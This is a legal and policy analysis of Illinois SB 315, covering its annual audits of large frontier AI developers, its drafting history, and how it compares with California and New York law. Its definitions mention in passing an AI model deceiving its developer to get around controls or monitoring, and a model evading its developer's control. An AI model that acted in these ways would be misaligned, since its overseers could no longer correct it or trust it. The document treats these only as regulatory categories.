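# Illinois SB 315 and its requirement for annual independent audits of frontier AI developers

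## What the law requires and which companies must be audited

Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act ("the Act"), regulates the most powerful AI models and the companies that develop them. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, give the public basic facts about each new model they release, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with Section 10, which contains the planning and publishing duties. California and New York have similar laws, but no US law had required such an audit before, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028, so no audit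 under the Act has taken place yet.

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the Agency") administers the Act. It receives the companies' filings and incident reports, charges the companies for its costs, and must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report starting in 2029. The state Attorney General enforces the Act by suing for civil penalties. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

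### The terms the Act defines

Section 5 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A *foundation model* is an AI model with broad training data and general-purpose output that people can adapt to many different tasks. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the very large collection of numbers that make up the model, and engineers measure the size of that computation by counting its arithmetic operations.

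A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that number, while a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days.

Most of the other duties depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The property figure in the enrolled text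 is $1,000,000,000, though some press reports have given it as $1 million. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count toward it.

This definition excludes information that anyone can already find in similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The single-incident condition excludes much more. If a model helped a thousand separate fraudsters steal $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion but probably would not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act.

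A *frontier AI framework* (or "framework") is a company's written set of technical and organizational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. Each large developer writes its own. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what the company does then, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The Act does not set a level of safety the company must reach. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

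A developer publishes a *transparency report* when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state how far outside evaluators took part, and provide these summaries in machine-readable form. A company that already publishes a "system card" or "model card," the technical document that usually accompanies a release, can include the information there.

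There are four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

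Only the last of these can happen without harm to anyone or anything. A theft of model weights that injures nobody is not, by itself, a critical safety incident. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

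### Who counts as a large frontier developer

The audit duty falls only on a *large frontier developer*, and a company meets that description by passing two tests.

The first concerns computing power. A frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model or begins to train one, so a company can come under the Act before its model is finished. "Person" covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, which excludes government laboratories. The count of operations includes the original training run and later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. For example, if a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model, even though the base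 model was below the threshold.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Act's computing-power threshold to Executive Order 14110, a federal order that set reporting requirements for models at the same threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI training, considers computing power a useful proxy for a model's capabilities because performance on standard tests rises with it. The proxy is rough, and the Act does not cover a model trained just below the threshold, however capable it is. Epoch also warns that a fixed threshold will cover more models over time unless regulators raise it. The Act has no mechanism for raising it, though the Agency may recommend changes to the law in its annual report.

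The second test is whether the developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All of their revenue counts, from AI or anything else, although the Daily Herald's report on the signing described the law as covering models that generate more than $500 million. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A laboratory with $50 million in sales therefore meets this test if it belongs to a group with $10 billion. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, which the Act does not define.

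Section 10 contains no territorial limit, but the separate filing duty in Section 18 applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. Latham & Watkins treats that connection to the state as a condition for the Act as a whole. The condition would exclude few companies, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to use, so a company that sells access to customers in Chicago presumably meets it.

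### Modified versions of another company's model

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and modify them. The Act is unclear about what happens when a second company does so, but an earlier draft was more explicit. On May 19, 2026, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed Senate Amendment 2. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contains its text, which had two extra sentences in the definition of "frontier developer." One excluded a model's original developer when an unaffiliated person created a modified version, and the other included the person who made that version if they met the definition's requirements with respect to it. Two days later Edly-Allen filed Senate Amendment 4, which the Illinois General Assembly published under the same title. It only deleted those two sentences and contained no explanation.

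The deletion probably closed a loophole for original developers. Read literally, the first sentence could have exempted a company from the entire Act as soon as anyone else fine-tuned its model. The drafters more likely meant that the company should not be responsible for the modified version, but the final text no longer settles that question.

It is unclear whether a company that modifies another developer's model must count the computing power used to train the original. For example, a firm might download an open model that its maker trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^22. On a broad reading, the original run belongs in the total, so the tuned model is a frontier model and the firm has trained it. On a narrow reading, a frontier developer must itself train with more than 10^26 operations, and this firm used a ten-thousandth of that. The wording supports either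 reading. The deleted second sentence would have done little to resolve this, because it covered modifiers only if they met the definition anyway.

Startups raised this worry while the bill was before the Senate. Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, argued that smaller companies adapting large or open models "typically fall into that definition," and that audits would be an expensive burden on firms with few or no lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The complaint about audits is weak for small firms, because on either reading a company doesn't need an audit if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, is $500 million or less. The broad reading would still require such a company to publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, because those duties apply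 to every frontier developer, but the civil penalties in Section 25 apply only to large ones.

Kudon made a stronger point about the revenue threshold. He told Schweikert that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in an industry growing this fast, and the Act does not adjust the figure for inflation or growth. A company that sells a popular product built on someone else's open model and has annual revenue of, say, $600 million has the most reason to worry. If the broad reading is right, it would need a framework and an annual audit, even though it never trained a large model from scratch.

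### Which companies probably qualify today

No official list of covered developers exists yet. Schweikert gave Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California and New York use the same two thresholds as Illinois, so, as Latham & Watkins point out, a developer covered in either state will almost certainly be covered in Illinois too.

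For companies of this size, revenue is easier to establish from outside than computing power. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, it began with developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. For lesser-known laboratories, it looked for models that matched the test scores of models already known to be that large. Epoch's review is dated, since the original GPT-4 was among its yardsticks, and owning the hardware does not prove that a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the safest guesses for companies that must be audited. Microsoft, xAI and NVIDIA are plausible, and ByteDance would also need the required connection to Illinois.

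Better evidence of which companies are covered should be available in 2027, because the Agency must publish the names of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements. That list will still depend on companies correctly judging that they are covered.

### When each duty begins

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later. Most provisions apply from the earlier date, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies.

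| Date | What begins | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Transparency reports, incident reports, the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protections | All frontier developers |
| January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement and fee, risk summaries in transparency reports, regular summaries to the Agency of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |
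| January 1, 2028 | Framework and annual audit | Large frontier developers |
| January 1, 2029 | First annual report due | The Agency |

Because the law's requirements take effect at different times, a large developer's transparency report during 2027 must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little in practice because California has required frameworks since January 2026.

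The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year. If a developer that has already trained a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028, even as early as March, it becomes large on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty begins 90 days later, on April 1, 2029.

The framework requirement has no such delay. The same company must have a framework published and in operation on January 1, 2029, with a disclosure statement on file that day. The company can anticipate this deadline from its own accounts. A company that already has the revenue and then decides to train its first frontier model gets less warning. If it begins training on June 1, 2029, its framework is due immediately and its audit duty begins on August 30.

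The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A large developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act also does not specify what period an audit must cover, or whether "annually" means once in each calendar year or within twelve months of the last engagement. An auditor hired in January 2028 would be reviewing a framework that Illinois had required for only a few days, so a company has a legitimate reason to schedule the work for late in the year. The first published reports might well not appear until 2029.

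### The disclosure statement and its fee

From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the Agency and have paid a fee before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement lists the company's identity and every name it trades under, its principal address and any Illinois offices, and three contacts, the first of whom answers government inquiries.

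If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did at any time in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so many will have no one to list. The company must renew the statement every year, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

Instead of a fixed fee, each large developer pays a pro rata share of the Agency's expected cost of administering the Act that year, plus a share of any shortfall from earlier years. "Pro rata" could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue, and the Act does not specify which. With perhaps half a dozen companies paying, the difference could be considerable. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the Agency itself may impose after a hearing. However, the penalty clause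 refers to anyone operating a "large frontier model," a term missing from the Act's definitions.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advised companies that the form and filing instructions would be on the Agency's website. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks to go, the Agency appeared not to have published a form, a fee or any guidance.

The Agency has little power to resolve the larger uncertainties. An earlier version of the bill would have authorized it to issue implementing rules, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Do Counties Have a Stake in Artificial Intelligence Regulation?*, but the enrolled Act has no such clause. The Agency can decide what goes on the disclosure form and can designate federal rules as equivalent to the state's. The Act gives it no express authority to decide, for instance, whether a fine-tuned copy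 of an open model makes its owner a frontier developer. That question may not be settled until the Attorney General takes a company to court.

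## How Illinois came to require audits when California and New York did not

Legislators wrote audit clauses similar to the Act's into California's SB 1047 in 2024 and into early versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, but none of those clauses became law. Illinois then borrowed New York's wording, changed it heavily in about a week, and passed it with almost no opposition.

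### California's two attempts

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have gone beyond disclosure by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm. According to the bill digest on Legiplex, a legislation-tracking service, each developer would also have had to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 1, 2026 to check its compliance. The developer would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the state Attorney General on request.

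Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticized the bill for choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He did not single out the audits, so the veto is weak evidence of how California would have treated a standalone audit requirement.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in California in 2025 as a narrower bill focused on disclosure. By that summer it also required annual independent audits starting in 2030. The legislature deleted that requirement in September, shortly before passing the bill, even though the audits were more than four years away. Newsom signed the bill without it. In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had recorded that the state Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Their pressure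 may well explain the deletion, but their stated position was on the bill as a whole, so it doesn't prove that the audits were what they most wanted removed.

### New York's clause and when it disappeared

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act on March 27, 2025. His original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required every large developer to hire a third party each year to independently audit its compliance. The auditor's report had to assess the company's steps to comply, identify any noncompliance, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures and responsible people it relies on to meet its commitments. After the lead auditor signed the report, the company would publish a redacted copy and let the state Attorney General read the full one.

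That auditor would have had a much harder job than an auditor in Illinois. The section of the bill under audit required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that created such a risk. The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether a model was safe enough to release. Section 10 of the Illinois Act contains no such rule, although the audit wording is very similar.

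The clause was still in the first amended version, which the New York State Senate printed on June 3. The next version, dated June 9, no longer had the clause or the section protecting employees who report dangers. The Senate published that version under the original title. Both houses passed it on June 12, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*.

The legislature gave no reason for the deletion. A few weeks earlier, a coalition had sent legislators a letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, that cited the annual audits by subsection number as an example of requirements that would act as barriers to entry for new developers. The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced the deletion. However, the letter mainly objected to regulating models before their release, and the bill kept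 its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so the legislature did not simply give the coalition what it wanted.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating amendments that legislators would pass in the new year. The amendments became law on March 27, 2026, and replaced the whole text with one much closer to SB 53. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the new text's two classes of covered developer as borrowed from California.

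Published accounts disagree about whether New York requires an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Dougherty reported for Capitol News Illinois that New York requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify.

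New York requires no audit. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one. The new article's transparency section covers frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions, and none of the article's ten section titles refers to an audit. The law firms Cooley and DWT (in DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*) both conclude that neither New York nor California requires one.

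NYU Stern's account is therefore right that New York dropped an audit requirement but wrong about when. The clause was removed three days before the legislature passed the bill, so the later negotiations with the governor cannot have been the cause. Dougherty's version may come from a misreading of the 2025 drafts, which set an annual duty starting "ninety days after a developer first qualifies" as large. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* made a similar mistake in June 2025, listing third-party audits among the bill's requirements when the legislature had just passed a text without them.

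On May 15, 2026, Gounardes tried to restore the audit requirement by introducing a bill that would make large developers hire a "third party verifier" every year. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces the bill and the sponsor's memo, in which Gounardes argues that the RAISE Act obliges companies to follow their safety plans but provides no way to check that they do. Without one, he writes, disputes about compliance are argued in the press, the Attorney General may lack the resources to investigate every company, and each company is tempted to cut corners because it suspects its rivals of doing so. The last recorded action on the bill is its referral to a Senate committee.

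### From a placeholder bill to SB 315

Illinois legislators had been working on frontier AI for at least a year before SB 315. Representative Daniel Didech proposed the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025). In 2026 he sponsored HB 4705, which Anthropic supported, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored a Senate version, SB 3261. HB 4705 went further on child safety than SB 315 later did. Moore reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (2026) that HB 4705 would have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children to the Attorney General and keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors are likely to use.

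A rival bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms were again defined as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol before releasing the model. The bill did not require audits, so no outsider would have checked before any disaster whether the developer had followed its protocol.

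OpenAI reportedly supported SB 3444 and its limits on liability. By April, it was also speaking well of California and New York's approach. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told a Senate committee that month that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel," Dougherty reported. A month later OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which gives developers no immunity and does not change their liability under other laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* attributed part of the bill's success to a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate, apparently OpenAI.

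The Senate held two long hearings in April on nearly four dozen AI bills. In private, legislators negotiated with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in the state capital. Edly-Allen told Moore she switched her support from her own bill to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in those talks. She did not list them, so it's unclear whether the child protection duties were among the red lines or simply went into other bills in the Senate's eight-bill package.

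Senate President Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025 as a placeholder titled "BUSINESS-TECH," and the bill stalled that April, according to the history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. On May 11, 2026, Edly-Allen filed Senate Amendment 1, which replaced the bill's entire text.

### How the amendments changed the audit

The audit clause in Amendment 1 is nearly identical to the one in New York's earlier drafts. Both require the same four-part report and an unredacted copy kept for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and they share long stretches of wording. Illinois seems to have started from New York's June 3 version, the last draft that still had an audit in it. Gounardes's March 2025 text gave the state the unredacted audit report, while the June 3 version allowed only redactions required by federal law. The Illinois General Assembly's text of Amendment 1 has the June wording.

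Amendment 1 contained little about the auditor. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained in committee on May 13 that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbor from being the auditor. Six days later, Edly-Allen filed Amendment 2, which rewrote the auditor clause.

| | Amendment 1 (May 11) | Amendment 2 (May 19) |
|---|---|---|
| First audits due | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
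| Who may audit | Any third party | A third party with demonstrated competence and no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it; pay cannot depend on the results |
| How to audit | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Access | Unredacted materials, as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules the developer may impose |
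| Main finding | Detailed assessment of the steps taken to comply | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" |
| Failures to report | Any identified noncompliance | "Material deviations," with an explanation and rationale |
| Details about the audit itself | Lead auditor's signature | Signature, personnel, conflicts of interest, methodology and information reviewed |
| Publication | Redacted report, no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
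| What the state may see | The report, minus only what federal law requires the developer to withhold | The report, minus anything the developer may redact from the public version |

Amendment 2 made the rules for auditors much stricter but made the audit's results less demanding for developers. Under Amendment 1, an auditor who found a missed deadline or a skipped test had to report it. Now the auditor must report it only if it is "material," a word the Act does not define. The change in the last row of the table could matter even more. A developer may redact trade secrets and cybersecurity details from the public report. Amendment 2 lets it withhold the same passages from the Agency and the Attorney General, who could have read most of them under Amendment 1.

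Schweikert reported that the amendments reflected requests from the Agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Who asked for which change is not public. Given Curran's complaint, the Republicans may have wanted the rules on competence. A company may have wanted the security rules and wider redactions, but the Agency might also have wanted to avoid holding sensitive details about dangerous models.

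Edly-Allen filed two more amendments on May 20 and 21. Neither changed the audit clause, so the bill that the General Assembly passed contains the version from Amendment 2. The Senate adopted all four amendments on May 21 and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5, with only Republicans against it. The House passed it without changes by 110 to 0 on May 27, sixteen days after the filing of Amendment 1. Curran signed on as a co-sponsor that day.

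Edly-Allen had some advantages over the legislators who had tried before. California and New York had already enacted the rest of the bill, so opponents had little except the audit left to fight. The audit now checked companies mostly against plans they wrote themselves. The subject also seemed more urgent than it had in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and Didech cited that decision as evidence that the risks were real. Support from two of the companies facing an audit probably also helped.

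### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI's stated reason was uniformity. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, told Moore that the United States should ultimately have national standards, but that without federal action, state laws like those of Illinois, California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach." She also said that clear rules on safety, transparency, incident reporting and accountability were increasingly important as AI systems became more powerful. She did not specifically mention audits in the statement. Uniformity is a good reason to support a third state's version of a common law, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would accept the one major requirement that the other two states lacked.

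Anthropic's reasons are harder to establish. Its lobbyist James Hartmann told the Senate Executive Committee that the company supported the bill. Anthropic's requests influenced the amendments, and its representatives attended the signing. Its support for the stricter HB 4705 suggests that it was not just settling for the weakest bill available. Moore reported that both companies would have preferred a single federal law.

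Either self-interest or concern for safety could lead a company to this position. A developer that already publishes a framework and intends to follow it has relatively little to fear from an audit, and benefits if its competitors have to prove that they follow theirs. This resembles the argument in Gounardes's memo that companies cut corners because they suspect their rivals of doing so. Amendment 2 also gave developers a year longer to prepare than Amendment 1 had, and control over how auditors handle confidential material. But neither company gave these reasons in the statements that Moore and Dougherty reported.

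### The objections and the replies

The American Innovators Network made two main arguments against the audit, the first about cost. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, told Schweikert that startups would have to spend "much-needed capital" on lawyers and lobbyists to comply. The revenue threshold exempts small firms from the audit, so only companies above it would have to pay for one. Nobody has published a reliable price for this kind of audit, but if one cost $2 million, a company right at the threshold would spend 0.4% of its annual revenue on it. This is a real expense, particularly for a company that is losing money, but a company of that size is past the startup stage and already has lawyers.

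Kudon also argued that the plan had been for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier AI laws, and that Illinois's addition "kind of violates the principle." TechNet, an association of technology executives, and other trade groups opposed the audit, arguing that no established standards exist for carrying it out.

Illinois's audit rule requires nothing that California or New York prohibits. A developer can write one framework covering the ten subjects that all three laws list, publish it once, and have an auditor check it for Illinois. Because the underlying duties are so similar, the audit would also give some indication of compliance in the other two states. DWT still considers the three laws substantially harmonized, but it warns developers to plan for the differences, including the audit. The companies with the most to gain from a common standard also supported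 the bill, which suggests that they did not see the audit as a serious threat to that standard.

Kudon's concern looks stronger if more states follow Illinois. Gounardes's bill in New York would require the verifier to examine whether a company's redactions were justified and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk match the verifier's findings. The Illinois clause does not list either item separately. From 2029, only firms accredited by New York could do the verification. A company covered by both laws might be able to hire one firm for both, but it would need two reports with different contents, and a firm acceptable in Illinois might not have New York's accreditation. If a few more states passed their own versions, companies could face the patchwork they say they want to avoid.

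Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at a University of Pennsylvania lab that researches AI governance, criticized the bill from the opposite direction, calling it a positive development but a low baseline. He told Schweikert that the real question was whether laws like this would lead to stronger ones or whether their modest requirements would "get locked in as the long-term norm." The push for a common standard makes that worry more serious, because each state that copies the template gives the next one a reason not to go further. Illinois is a partial counterexample, since it copied the template but added an audit requirement.

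### How the three laws compare

All three laws refer to third parties, but not all of them require outside scrutiny. Each requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. These third parties are evaluators who test a model or the protections around it. For example, an evaluator might try to get a model to help design a pathogen. Each law also requires the developer to state in its transparency reports the extent to which these evaluators were involved.

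None of this requires a developer to hire an evaluator. A company could write that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful, report that it consulted none for its latest model, and still have provided the description the law requires. NYU Stern's article cites a similar commitment from a published framework, "we may also solicit external expert input," as too vague to audit.

All three laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a firmer promise has more legal force. A company that promises to have an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks before release, and then skips the test for one model, has broken the law in all three states. In California and New York, the Attorney General would have to learn of this from an employee, a journalist or the company's own disclosures. In Illinois, an independent auditor should ask for the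 laboratory's report and notice that there isn't one. But the auditor does not run the biological test, and hiring an auditor does not oblige the company to promise such tests.

The table compares California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. DWT describes the anonymous internal reporting channel for whistleblowers as an Illinois addition, but California's law also requires one, and Cooley lists internal reporting mechanisms among the features the two states share.

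| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes its use of them; no duty to hire any | Same | Same |
| Framework | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027; must describe practices "in detail" | From January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk |
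| Reports on risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same | Same |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provisions in the RAISE Act | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers; access to the Attorney General's hotline |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

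## What the audit examines and what it leaves out

Section 10(d) of the Act requires a large developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section." The auditor therefore only has to check compliance with Section 10. That section is headed "Frontier AI framework," but it also covers transparency reports, risks from internal use, false statements and redactions. The duties to report incidents, file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers are in other sections.

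In the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly, Section 10(d) limits the audit to "this Section," but gives the auditor unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under "this Act." The drafters used both phrases in one subsection, so they probably intended the difference. Some law firms have described a wider audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) told Skadden's clients in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor will check compliance with "the Act's obligations," and McDermott refers to compliance with the Illinois law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) correctly limits the audit to Section 10, the section on frameworks. Wilson Sonsini (2026) limits it to the "AI framework requirements," a phrase that could lead a reader to overlook the other duties in that section.

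One provision, Section 17, supports a wider reading. It lets a company comply with the Act by following equivalent federal rules, which must include audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting." Those audits must be at least as strict as the Illinois audit. The drafters may have believed that the Illinois audit also covered incident reporting, although the duty to report incidents is in Section 15. But a clause about federal rules is a weak reason to expand a duty that Section 10(d) states plainly. A cautious company could still ask its auditor to check incident reporting, which would add little to the audit's cost if the company had few incidents to report.

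### The duties under audit

The largest part of the audit concerns the framework and whether the company has followed it. The company decides what to write about each of the ten required subjects, so what the auditor can check depends on what the company has promised.

| Subject the framework must address | What an auditor might check |
|---|---|
| Use of national standards, international standards and industry best practices | Whether the company follows the standards it names |
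| Thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | Whether staff assessed each model against those thresholds |
| Mitigations (safeguards) based on the results | Whether the promised safeguards were in place |
| Review of the assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | Whether the review came before the decision, and who took part |
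| Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether any promised outside tests took place |
| Updates to the framework, and how the company decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report | Whether the company updated the framework when its own criteria called for it |
| Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | Whether access to the weights matched the description |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Whether staff followed the response plan |
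| Internal governance to make sure the company carries out these processes | Whether the responsible people and committees did their work |
| Risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight | Whether the company assessed the models its own staff use |

Other parts of Section 10 vary less from company to company. An auditor can use dated records to check whether the company reviewed its framework each year and published any material change on time. The auditor can also compare the risk assessment summary in a transparency report with the full internal results.

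A large developer must regularly send the Agency a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its framework must also describe how it assesses these risks, so an auditor can check whether the company made the promised assessments and sent summaries of them. Read alone, the summary requirement would let a company that made no assessments send nothing.

Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about the company's compliance with its framework. It allows redactions only when they are necessary for listed reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. The audit therefore covers both the company's statements and its redactions. Unlike Gounardes's New York bill, the Act does not require separate findings on them, so an auditor could give them less attention.

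Section 10 contains the audit requirement itself, so from the second year an auditor could check whether the company published the previous audit report on time.

### What falls outside

A company that reports a critical safety incident ten days after learning of it, when the Act allows 72 hours, has violated Section 15, but an auditor could still find that it complied with Section 10. The same is true of a company that files an inaccurate disclosure statement under Section 18 or retaliates against a whistleblower in violation of Section 20.

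A company can bring some of these matters into the audit through its own framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI rules, OpenAI commits to gathering information about a reportable incident and reporting it to the authorities "within the required deadlines." If the framework OpenAI uses for Illinois includes that commitment, a late incident report would also violate the framework, and the auditor would have to consider it.

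Whistleblowing is less likely to enter the audit this way, because it is not one of the ten subjects. A company could still describe a reporting channel as part of its internal governance. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff a way to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. But that policy is voluntary, and Anthropic uses a different document to meet its legal duties.

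Anthropic and OpenAI both separate their legal compliance documents from their voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) keeps the practices that go beyond its legal duties in a separate Preparedness Framework. There are ordinary reasons to have two documents. For instance, OpenAI's voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. But if both companies keep this division in Illinois, an auditor would check compliance with the legal document, and the more ambitious promises would mostly be outside the audit.

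The ban on false statements could bring some voluntary commitments within the audit's scope. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, an analysis of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Missing that deadline would not violate Section 10 unless the legal framework contained the same promise. But if Anthropic missed it and then told the public that it had kept to its policy, the statement might be materially misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk, and an auditor would have reason to examine it.

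### Coverage, conduct and truthfulness

An auditor working through Section 10 has to determine whether the framework covers the ten subjects, whether the company followed it, and whether the company's public statements were true. A company can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If its framework omits internal use, the framework is incomplete even if staff assess internal use carefully. If a company with a complete framework releases a model before finishing a promised test, it has failed to follow the framework. It would still have failed if it admitted this in the transparency report, and claiming that the test was finished would add a false statement.

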